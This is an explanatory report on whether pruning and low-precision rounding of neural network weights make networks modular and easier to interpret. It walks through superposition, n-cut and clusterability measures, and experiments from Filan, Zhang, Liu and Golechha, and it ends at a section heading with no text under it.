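# Sparse and low-precision weights as tools for making neural networks modular and easier to explain

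## What do modularity, sparse weights and low precision mean?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the outputs are right on a great many examples. This produces a working program without explaining how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain it by describing in human terms what the parts of a trained network compute.

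Sparsification, or pruning, sets most of a network's weights to exactly zero, which in effect removes connections from the network. Quantisation rounds weights to a small set of allowed values, so that each one takes only a few bits of memory. Both methods come from engineering. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) describes rounding from 16 bits to 8, 4 or fewer as a standard way to make large language models smaller and faster. Interpretability researchers hope that a network simplified in these ways will split into nearly separate modules, and that the remaining weights will show which parts of the computation matter.

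### Why a dense network is hard to read

Most networks consist of layers of units, also called neurons, and each unit holds one number at a time, its activation. A weight matrix carries the activations of one layer to the next. It has a row for every receiving unit and a column for every sending unit, and the entry W_ij sets how strongly sender j affects receiver i. The receiver adds up whatever arrives:

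y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n

A unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by a weight and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, for instance by replacing negative totals with zero. Suppose three units with activations 2, 1 and 5 feed into a unit through weights 0.5, −1 and 0.1. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

In a dense network, one with few zero weights, nearly every term in every such sum affects the result. Am8ryllis's post *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* lists this as one reason language models are hard to understand, since every input affects every output to some extent and it is difficult to tell which connections are important. In a small network with three layers of 100 units each between its input and its output, one input can reach one output by 100 × 100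 × 100 routes, or one million, if no weight is zero.

The units are also hard to interpret. Many respond to several unrelated things, so a reader can't simply label each one and study the connections between the labels. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. This is called polysemanticity, and the usual explanation for it is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this is a car" or "this text is inside quotation marks". *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two terms. Polysemanticity is something people observe in neurons, while superposition is an account of how the network stores features.

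Two units can represent three features if the features overlap. The two activations define a point on a plane, and each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. The reading for a feature is how far the point lies along its direction. When only feature A is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and replacing negative readings with zero removes the error. When A and B are both present at strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. When all three are present at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is zero. Overlap therefore causes much less error when features seldom occur together.

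If this is how networks work, a dense network approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse one, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Researchers could therefore train the sparse network directly or try to untangle the dense one afterwards. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2023), first built sparsity into the architecture, but counterexamples persuaded them that this would not prevent polysemanticity. They turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the original activity from the list. SAEs became the standard tool, but they have known weaknesses. Gao and colleagues object that the resulting explanations may partly reflect the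 abstraction that the researcher chose. Duan cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained SAEs on identical data from different random starting points and got substantially different features.

In 2026, researchers disputed whether superposition is as severe as the argument above assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. Cammarata had helped to find the original examples of superposition and now calls them misreadings. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function when their positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 7% have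 two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one function.

Two later papers from different groups reach similar but more qualified conclusions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about password cracking and for a question about the Gospels. It adds the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, so its role is more consistent than its inputs suggest. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that most neurons in a newer Qwen model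 have a single dominant role, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this gives a full explanation. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture, since neurons act in combination. That seems right, and it matters here because superposition was never the only argument for sparse weights. Even if every unit in a dense layer were perfectly labelled, the layer's activity would still pass through a weight matrix full of nonzero entries.

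### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that carries out one behaviour. Anthropic (2025) describes circuits as the processes by which features interact to produce an output. Gao and colleagues use a more literal definition that suits sparse networks. They define a circuit as a graph in which each node is a neuron or one of the channels through which the network's layers read and write values, and each edge is a nonzero entry in a weight matrix. Setting a weight to zero therefore removes an edge from the graph. The simplest circuit has one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another, which makes three nodes and two edges.

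Researchers use ablation to check that a proposed circuit actually performs the task. They remove a part of the network, or fix its activation at a constant such as zero or the part's average value, and see what changes. Gao and colleagues use the average over the training text and call this mean-ablation. It removes the information the part carries about the particular input but keeps its activation at the usual level, so the rest of the network isn't given a value that it has almost never received.

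Ablation can test whether a circuit is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed, and necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit is removed. Ablation can also test claims about a whole network. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through their model, and its loss, which measures prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This is sparse activity, which is easy to confuse with sparse weights. A network may use few neurons at any one moment and still connect every neuron to every other.

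### Removing the smallest weights

Sparsity is the fraction of a network's weights that are exactly zero. If 900,000 of a network's million weights are zero, its sparsity is 90%. The most common way to make a network sparse is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, traces the method's use in deep networks to 2015 work by Han and colleagues.

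1. Train the network until it stops improving.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value, ignoring their signs.
3. Set the smallest to zero, say the bottom fifth, and hold them there.
4. Train again, starting from the values that the surviving weights already have, so that they can make up for the loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network reaches the sparsity wanted.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes a version that removes the same fraction of the remaining weights in every round. If that fraction is a fifth, 80% of the weights are left after one round, 64% after two and about 11% after ten. A variant from research on "lottery tickets" changes step 4. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks with Self-Supervision* (2020) describes how Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to the values they had at or shortly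 after the start of training, and found that the small network could still learn well from those values.

*Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) explains the method by comparing a weight's size to the strength of a synapse. A weak connection presumably contributes less to the final prediction. Trained networks usually have many small weights, because the weights tend to form a bell curve around zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), another survey, calls the method one of the simplest and one of the most effective. The method extends naturally from single weights to whole rows or columns, and so to whole neurons.

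But size is a stand-in for importance, and the ranking ignores the inputs. In the three-sender example above, the smallest weight, 0.1, supplies the whole result because its sender is very active and the other two terms cancel, so pruning it drops the total from 0.5 to zero. Retraining may repair the damage, which is one reason for step 4. A weight can also become important only after its neighbours are pruned. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* describes a 2016 method, Dynamic Network Surgery, that lets pruned weights return if they turn out to matter. It cut the number of weights in AlexNet, an image classifier, more than 17-fold. Conversely, even large incoming weights have no effect if their neuron has lost all its outgoing connections.

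### Rounding the rest

Quantisation keeps every weight but moves it to the nearest value on a grid. The simplest grid has evenly spaced values centred on zero, and the distance between neighbours is the rounding step s. For b bits,

s = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

One of the b bits stores the sign, and the other b − 1 can count up to 2^(b−1) − 1, so the formula sets the step size s to make the largest weight map to the largest integer. With 8 bits the integers run from −127 to 127, as *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) notes. Rounding a weight w means dividing it by s, taking the nearest integer, and multiplying by s again. The error is at most half a step, a bound that *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) states for the same formula.

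Take a group of weights whose largest absolute value is 0.1, and round the weight 0.0372.

| Bits | Rounding step s | 0.0372 / s | Nearest integer | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000787 | 47.24 | 47 | 0.0370 |
| 4 | 0.0143 | 2.60 | 3 | 0.0429 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

At 8 bits the weight loses its third significant digit and is off by about half a per cent. At 4 bits even the first digit has changed, and the error is about 15%. The loss is easier to see in binary. The 8-bit version stores the integer 47, which is 0101111 after the sign, whereas the 4-bit version has room for only three digits after the sign and stores 011, or 3. The last four digits, 1111, are gone. These are the least significant bits, the ones that change the value least, and here they were worth almost a whole step of the coarser grid, so that rounding pushed the remaining digits up from 010 to 011.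 (The two grids do not line up exactly, so this is a close picture and not an identity.)

Rounding also prunes, since any weight smaller than about 0.007 in magnitude becomes zero on the 4-bit grid. The 2-bit grid has only three values, −0.1, 0 and 0.1. A single outlier can cause more weights to round to zero. If the largest weight in the group were 1 instead of 0.1, the 4-bit step would be ten times as wide and 0.0372 would become zero. Choosing a separate s for each small group of weights limits the effect of outliers, and Duan's experiments use one for every output channel of a matrix.

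Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) use "quantization" in another sense in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that what a network knows comes in indivisible chunks, which they call quanta, such as the ability to retrieve one fact or run one algorithm. They suggest the terms "knowledge quantization" or "skill quantization" to distinguish this idea from low-precision arithmetic. In this report, quantisation always means rounding.

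### Fewer values, fewer connections

The simplest hope for rounding weights is that fewer possible values leave less to describe. A matrix of a million weights takes 16 million bits at 16 bits each, and 4 million at 4 bits each. Zeros save far more. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 20 bits to record its position and 4 bits to record its value, for a total of about 24,000 bits. Am8ryllis's post takes the idea to its limit and proposes rounding a network until it turns into logic gates. But a shorter description is not always easier to read, since a compressed file is much harder to read than the original text.

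A sparse network should have fewer paths to trace because it has fewer connections. In the earlier network with three layers of 100 units, a million routes join one input to one output. If every input and every unit keeps just three outgoing connections, only 81 routes lead from that input to all the outputs combined, few enough for a person to follow by hand. Gao and colleagues similarly expect that the fewer edges a component of their models has in total, the easier its circuit should be to trace.

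A network is modular to the degree that it splits into groups of units with strong links inside each group and weak links between them. This depends on where the zero weights fall, not just how many there are. For example, a layer with four inputs and four outputs might have 8 nonzero weights out of 16. If the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs, the layer consists of two separate networks that can be studied independently. If instead each output depends on the input with the same number and the next one, with the fourth output depending on the fourth and first inputs, the sparsity is still 50%, but all the units are connected in a ring. Researchers therefore measure the split itself, for instance with the n-cut, which is lower when groups have less connection between them relative to their total connection.

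Groups of units with few connections between them may still not do different jobs, since each group could do half of every task. A network has functional modularity when its groups also do separate jobs. Researchers can look for this with ablation, which means switching off one group and checking whether the network loses one ability and keeps the others.

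## Does pruning make a network more modular?

Deleting weights does not necessarily split a network into separate pieces. In the ring described above, half of the weights were zero and the units were still all connected. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, still had a biological reason to expect modules. Every connection in a living network uses resources, and pressure to save on connections plausibly leads to separate groups. Their experiments on small image classifiers mostly supported this expectation, but the effect was modest, and later tests did not find it in every kind of network.

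### The cost of connections

A brain has to build its wiring and supply it with energy, and signals take time to travel along it. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated evolution to test whether such demands produce modules. Their small networks took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether one target pattern appeared in the left half and another in the right half. The two halves can be judged separately and combined only at the end. In 50 trials, only correct answers helped a network reproduce. In another 50, short wiring also helped, but less than correct answers did.

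After 25,000 generations, the researchers scored the networks by Q, which compares the number of connections inside a network's groups, when it is divided as well as possible, with the number expected by chance. Q was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the trials with the cost and in none of the trials without it. When the researchers changed the question to whether a pattern appeared on either side, networks that had evolved with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without it.

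The result also held when the cost was the number of connections regardless of their length, which is the closest match to pruning. Selecting for accuracy alone did not favor modules, because networks with perfect accuracy existed at both high and low levels of modularity. But the cost raised Q even on a task that had no separate parts because the answer depended on all eight pixels at once. Modules in a network evolved with a connection cost are therefore weak evidence that its task has separate parts. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), a follow-up, found that connection costs also made evolved networks hierarchical, with modules nested inside larger modules.

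### Scoring a division of the network

Filan, Hod and colleagues looked for modules in a trained network by first turning its weights into a graph. Each neuron, including the input pixels and final outputs, became a node. The strength of the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers was the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph left out the signs of the weights, the biases (the constants that each neuron adds to its total), the direction of the signal, and any neuron that had lost all its weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which superseded the 2020 paper, used the same graph.

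They scored a division of this graph into k groups, X_1 to X_k, by the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X_1, rest) / vol(X_1) + … + W(X_k, rest) / vol(X_k)

W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in X, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end. Some authors halve the whole sum, so their scores are half as large.

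Suppose inputs a and b feed outputs c and d, with weights a–c 0.9, b–d 0.8, a–d 0.1 and b–c 0.2. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, the edges between them are a–d and b–c, with a total strength of 0.3. The volume of {a, c} is 1.0 for a plus 1.1 for c, or 2.1, and the volume of {b, d} is 1.9. The score is 0.3/2.1 + 0.3/1.9, or about 0.30.

If the same four edge strengths are rearranged so that both inputs feed mostly into c (a–c 0.9, b–c 0.8, a–d 0.1 and b–d 0.2), the best division is still {a, c} and {b, d}. But the edges between the groups now add up to 0.9, and the score rises to 0.9/2.7 + 0.9/1.3, or about 1.03. Dividing the score by the number of groups, k, turns it into a probability. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge ends at its neurons with a chance proportional to the edge's strength, n-cut/k is the chance that the edge leads out of the group. An edge inside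 the group has both ends there, so it counts twice, as it does in the volume. The chance is 15% in the original layout and 51% in the rearranged one.

Pruning the two smallest weights has opposite effects on the two layouts. In the original layout, it removes every weight between the groups, and the score falls to 0. In the rearranged layout, it cuts d off from the network but leaves a and b joined through c, and the best score rises to about 1.31. Pruning separates a network into groups only if the small weights already lie between them.

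Trying every division is impossible in a network with more than a thousand neurons, so the researchers used spectral clustering, which finds a good division without a search:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A, and each neuron's total edge strength on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons get similar numbers.
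4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates, and group the neurons that lie close together.

For the original layout, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector assigns every unit the same number. The second eigenvalue is about 0.30, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to a, 0.90 to c, −1 to b and −1.11 to d, so the method groups a with c and b with d. In the rearranged layout, the second eigenvalue is 0.86. A low second eigenvalue is thus a sign, available before anyone divides the network, that it is easy to divide into groups.

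### Why the shuffled copies are needed

Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the network has any, so its n-cut score needs something to compare it with. Comparing the score before and after pruning isn't enough, because a graph with fewer edges is easier to cut. Filan, Hod and colleagues trained networks on random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn, and pruning still lowered the average n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09.

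They therefore compared each network with copies in which they had randomly shuffled the entries of every weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the same weights, including the zeros, but puts them in random places. The copies of the noise-trained networks scored 2.08 on average, so all of the apparent gain came from sparsity. Filan, Casper and colleagues later called a low n-cut *absolute* clusterability and an n-cut below that of the shuffled copies *relative* clusterability. Only relative clusterability shows that training or pruning has arranged the weights in groups.

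### What happened in small image classifiers

The 2020 experiments used fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer can feed every neuron in the next, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10, in grey and at reduced size). After ordinary training, the researchers gradually pruned the networks to 90% sparsity while continuing to train them. They then divided each network into four groups of neurons and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. They trained ten networks for each setting, with and without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

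| Data | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of the pruned networks are more modular than chance, but the differences are small. On MNIST without dropout, about 50% of a typical group's edge strength leads out of the group, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Even in the best case, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, the figures are 43% and 50%. Filan, Hod and colleagues called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The pattern failed on CIFAR-10 without dropout, where half of the networks were less modular than every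 one of their shuffled copies. They also classified poorly, getting about 42% of test images right.

The 2021 paper gives scores from before and after pruning. It divides each network into 12 groups, so its scores are higher and can't be compared with those above. Untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Each entry below gives the average score for five networks, then the average for their shuffled copies.

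| Data | Dropout | Before pruning (network / copies) | After pruning (network / copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 10.02 / 10.17 | 8.88 / 9.18 |
| MNIST | yes | 9.97 / 10.30 | 8.35 / 9.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 9.88 / 10.08 | 8.69 / 9.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 9.70 / 10.05 | 8.11 / 9.13 |

The trained networks were already slightly more modular than their copies before pruning. On MNIST without dropout, pruning lowered the network's score by 1.14 and the copies' scores by 0.98, so most of the fall was a mechanical effect of sparsity. The gap still roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.30. With dropout, the gap after pruning was about three times as wide. Filan, Hod and colleagues left the reason open. Dropout might be expected to do the opposite, since it pushes each neuron to rely on many others, any of which may be dropped.

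These results depend on the number of groups and on how the weights are penalised. They are similar with 4, 7, 10 or 12 groups, but with two groups, no pruned network was more modular than all its copies. When Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularisation), the pruned MNIST networks had an n-cut of 10.06 and their copies 2.72, so these networks were far less modular than chance. With a penalty on squared weights (L2), the n-cut sometimes fell almost to zero because a handful of neurons had become disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained those networks until this no longer happened. That was reasonable, but the near-zero values show that n-cut can fall sharply while most of the network stays connected.

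To find where the modules come from, the group trained networks in 2020 on only 3,000 noise images, few enough to memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten were more modular than every shuffled copy. So modules appear with learning, even when what the networks learn is arbitrary. The group also shuffled only the surviving weights, leaving the zeros in place. These copies were more modular than the fully shuffled ones but less modular than the real networks. The modularity therefore depends partly on which connections pruning removed and partly on the sizes of the remaining weights.

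Networks should be more modular when their task has separate parts, and the 2021 paper partly confirms this. Its MNIST networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, so each digit could be read on its own. After pruning, these networks scored 0.72 below their copies, while networks that saw two digits of the same kind and only had to name them scored 0.11 below. With clothing pictures the difference was small, 0.41 against 0.35. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines to count should also have split into a part for each, but their scores fell between those of networks trained on either kind alone.

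*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also includes a preliminary test of what the groups do. The researchers divided a Fashion-MNIST network into ten groups and switched off one group's neurons in one layer at a time. In some cases, accuracy fell by more than a percentage point, and by more than it did when any of 100 random sets of the same size were switched off. This shows that those neurons matter as a set, but not that they have a distinct function. The researchers write that the paper "provides almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

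### Other kinds of network

Pruning did much less to make small convolutional networks modular. These networks slide small filters across an image, and the researchers treated each channel, the output of one filter, as a node. Before pruning, the networks scored about the same as their copies. After pruning, the plain MNIST networks scored 10.46 and their copies 10.03, so the real networks were less modular. None of the five was more modular than all its copies, and the result was the same on Fashion-MNIST. A larger convolutional network, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, became modular only when trained with dropout. With dropout alone, the pruned networks scored 6.34 against 7.98 for the copies, while without any regularisation they scored 8.13 against 3.60. Filan and colleagues also tested six well-known networks that other researchers had trained, without pruning, on ImageNet, a large collection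 of labelled photographs. All six were more modular than at least 99 of their 100 copies, some by tiny margins, such as 4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied the same test to a much larger kind of model. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with the architecture that language models use. The main pruning method, Wanda, ranks each weight by its size times the typical activation of its input, so it can keep a small weight whose input is very active. Zhang analysed the fully connected part of each of the model's 12 blocks separately, divided it into 12 groups, and measured how far its n-cut lay below the average of 20 shuffled copies. The gap was 0.27 in the dense model, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Retraining the dense model without pruning left the gap at 0.27, so the change comes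 from pruning, not from the retraining that follows. Pruning 10% or 30% of the weights did not change the gap.

When Zhang shuffled only the remaining weights, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Most of the added structure therefore comes from which weights were removed, and the sizes of the remaining weights are arranged hardly more modularly than in the dense model. The gap also varied by block, and at 90% sparsity it was 1.77 in one block and 0.22 in another. The most modular version classified about 62% of images correctly, compared with 84% for the dense model. At 70% sparsity, accuracy stayed within a few points of the original.

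Zhang's results suggest some caution about n-cut. In the dense model, 20% of the groups held less than 1% of their block's neurons, compared with about 40% in the pruned models. Together these groups contain at most 1.5% of the neurons, but n-cut adds one term for every group, whatever its size. A few tiny isolated groups could therefore lower the score noticeably while most neurons remain as entangled as before. Zhang does not report how much of the improvement comes from these groups.

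Researchers have also used other measures to find modules in pruned networks. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) studies randomly wired networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Pruning by any of three measures of a connection's place in the graph raised modularity in all three types of wiring and lowered global efficiency, which is high when short paths link most nodes. A rise in modularity after pruning is weaker evidence than a comparison with shuffled copies, because networks with fewer or shorter connections tend to be more modular anyway. Clune and colleagues saw this even in randomly generated networks.

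*Neural Sculpting* (2023) prunes a network and then clusters the units within each layer, on the hypothesis that units which help compute the same sub-function feed similar units later in the network. It also tests whether a layer has only one cluster or each unit forms its own cluster, results that spectral clustering with a fixed number of groups cannot return.

### Building the modules in

If pruning alone gives only modest modules, researchers can train for modularity directly. Filan and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first used the eigenvalues described above. A network divides easily if its second, third or fourth eigenvalue is low, and researchers can calculate how each weight affects an eigenvalue, so they added these three eigenvalues to the training loss as a penalty. They tested this on a small network trained on images of digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. With both the penalty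 and pruning, the n-cut was 5.51 against 6.31 for the copies, and seven of ten networks had a lower n-cut than every copy. With pruning alone, the n-cut was 7.11 against 7.43, and four of ten networks had a lower n-cut than every copy. The paper reports little loss of accuracy, which is true before pruning, but among the pruned networks the penalty reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, but it was still higher than that of the copies, which means the penalty made the weights more uneven without grouping them well.

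The other way was simpler and worked better. Before training, the researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. They multiplied every weight between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and every weight between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights unchanged, and then trained as usual. After pruning, the MNIST networks reached an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their copies and 8.88 for networks with an ordinary start, and they lost no accuracy. About 48% of a typical group's edge strength now led outside the group, compared with 74%. Because the tags were random, the groups existed before the network had seen any data. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to work within modules, which is different from finding the modules its task needs. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

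Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, let the modules emerge during training by charging for long connections, much as Clune and colleagues had done in evolution. They call the method brain-inspired modular training. It gives every neuron a position on a plane, with each layer in a row, and trains the network on

loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum over all weights of length × absolute weight)

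plus a similar charge for the biases. The number λ sets how much wiring costs. The length of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus the spacing between the rows. If the spacing is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 between neighbours directly above one another costs 0.05, and the same weight between neurons one unit apart sideways costs 0.55. Training alone can leave useful neurons stranded far from their partners, so every few hundred steps the method also swaps the positions of two neurons in a layer if that shortens the wiring. A swap moves each neuron's weights along with it and so changes nothing in what the network computes.

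The simplest success was a network that had to compute two formulas, one using only the inputs x_2 and x_4 and the other only x_1 and x_3. It split into two separate networks, visible in a drawing of the weights. An ordinary L1 penalty, which ignores the length of connections, produced sparse networks that were not modular. In the journal version of the paper, Liu and colleagues also measured modularity by comparing the connections inside groups with what would be expected by chance, and their method scored highest on every test problem. Accuracy on digit classification fell slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula rose about elevenfold from a very low level.

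Visible modules did not always do separate jobs. In a network trained to add two numbers modulo 59 (where the count restarts at 0 after 58), the method produced three parallel branches. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting, in which the branches reach the right answer together. Even changing the starting weights by about one part in a million altered the connections in the later layers, though the branches stayed mostly in place. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on small problems and leave open whether it would work on large models. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that an automatic search was faster and found better, sparser circuits in networks trained this way, but tested only small digit classifiers.

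Kang, Ding and Chen (2024), in *CRESPR*, built modularity into the pruning step. Their algorithm prunes a network into units whose connections are mostly internal, so that a reader can follow a subgroup of the inputs through the network to the classification. They also analyse the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and conclude that a modular network keeps its performance better than other equally sparse networks, especially when almost no weights are left. In their experiments, *CRESPR* outperformed the best existing pruning methods at high and extremely high sparsity. If the analysis is right, it might also help to explain why Zhang's gap grew so much between 70% and 90%, although neither pruning method that Zhang used was designed to produce modules. The evidence that the modules help people understand the network is weaker. Kang and colleagues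 illustrate it with one worked example, and Zhang notes that when Golechha and colleagues trained convolutional networks to be clusterable, the clusters were no more specialised for particular classes.

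## Are modular or pruned networks easier to explain?

A network can have weakly linked groups without being any easier to explain. Structural modularity is a property of the weights, so researchers can measure it without running the network, for instance with the n-cut, but they have to run the network to find functional modularity. Even functional modularity may not be enough for an explanation, because a group can have a distinct function that nobody can describe. A reader learns much more from "this group recognises trucks" than from "this group raises accuracy on trucks, deer and about half of the ships", however cleanly the group separates from the rest of the network.

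### Early tests

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, found that pruning ResNet-50, an image classifier, did not make more of its units interpretable. They used network dissection to count the units that matched a concept people recognise. This method compares where in an image a unit fires with where a labelled object, texture or colour appears. The count stayed about the same until more than 90% of the weights were gone and accuracy began to fall.

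In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for functional parts without first dividing the network into groups. They froze a trained network and learned a mask, a zero or a one for every weight, that kept only the weights needed for one subtask. If the masks for two subtasks overlap, the subtasks share weights. One of their networks added two separate pairs of numbers, and it mostly used different weights for each pair. Such a network has specialised parts, but anyone explaining it has to work out the same operation twice.

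In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) instead built small networks out of separate modules and checked whether the modules took on separate jobs. In general, the modules specialised only when the separation between them was extreme. Specialisation also needed a task with separable parts, and it was more likely when the network had few resources to spare.

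Another experiment suggests that the number of weights is a poor guide to how readable a network is. Researchers pruned a digit classifier from 26,432 weights to 539 and drew every remaining multiplication and addition as a graph. The network still classified 90.5% of the test images correctly, but the graph had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, and they found it hard to learn anything from it. They then pruned only the layers after the first. The resulting network kept 95% of its weights but was much easier to follow. Each first-layer neuron takes its input directly from the pixels, so its weights can be shown as a picture, which lets a person take in several hundred weights at a glance. Sparsity helped in the later layers, whose weights can't be shown this way.

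### Training a network to form clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, give the network its groups directly. They divide the inputs and outputs of a layer into k clusters and measure

C = (sum of W_ij² over pairs i, j in the same cluster) / (sum of W_ij² over all pairs)

The clusterability C is 1 if no weight crosses between clusters. If the weights have no structure and the k clusters are equally large, C is about 1/k, the share of the matrix that lies inside clusters.

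In the four-neuron example from the last section, the weights inside the groups were 0.9 and 0.8, and the weights between them were 0.1 and 0.2. The squares inside add up to 1.45 and the squares between to 0.05, so C is 1.45/1.50, or 0.97. Without squaring, the share would be only 0.85. In the rearranged layout, where one large weight crosses between the groups, C is 0.57. Squaring makes one large weight between groups lower C much more than several small ones do. Because C is a ratio, shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change it.

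Ordinary networks score badly. On a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, spectral clustering found two clusters with a C of only about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. To raise C, the researchers made it part of the training objective:

loss = prediction loss − λ × (sum of C over the chosen layers)

They set the clusters before training, much as Filan and colleagues did with their random tags, but used equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. Starting from clusters chosen by spectral clustering gave no lasting advantage.

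The penalty is effective at changing the weights. The table gives the clusterability of Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after two epochs of further training.

| Clusters | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

With four or eight clusters, the original model was no more clusterable than chance. After clustering, only about 3% to 5% of the squared weight crossed between clusters. The researchers also trained small digit and photograph classifiers, a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, and GPT-2 small, an older language model. The addition model solved its task completely even with every component fully clustered. Its internal frequency patterns closely resembled those that earlier researchers had found in an ordinary network, so it seems to have learned the same algorithm,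 although clustering changed where the computation takes place.

### The disappearance of the specialised clusters

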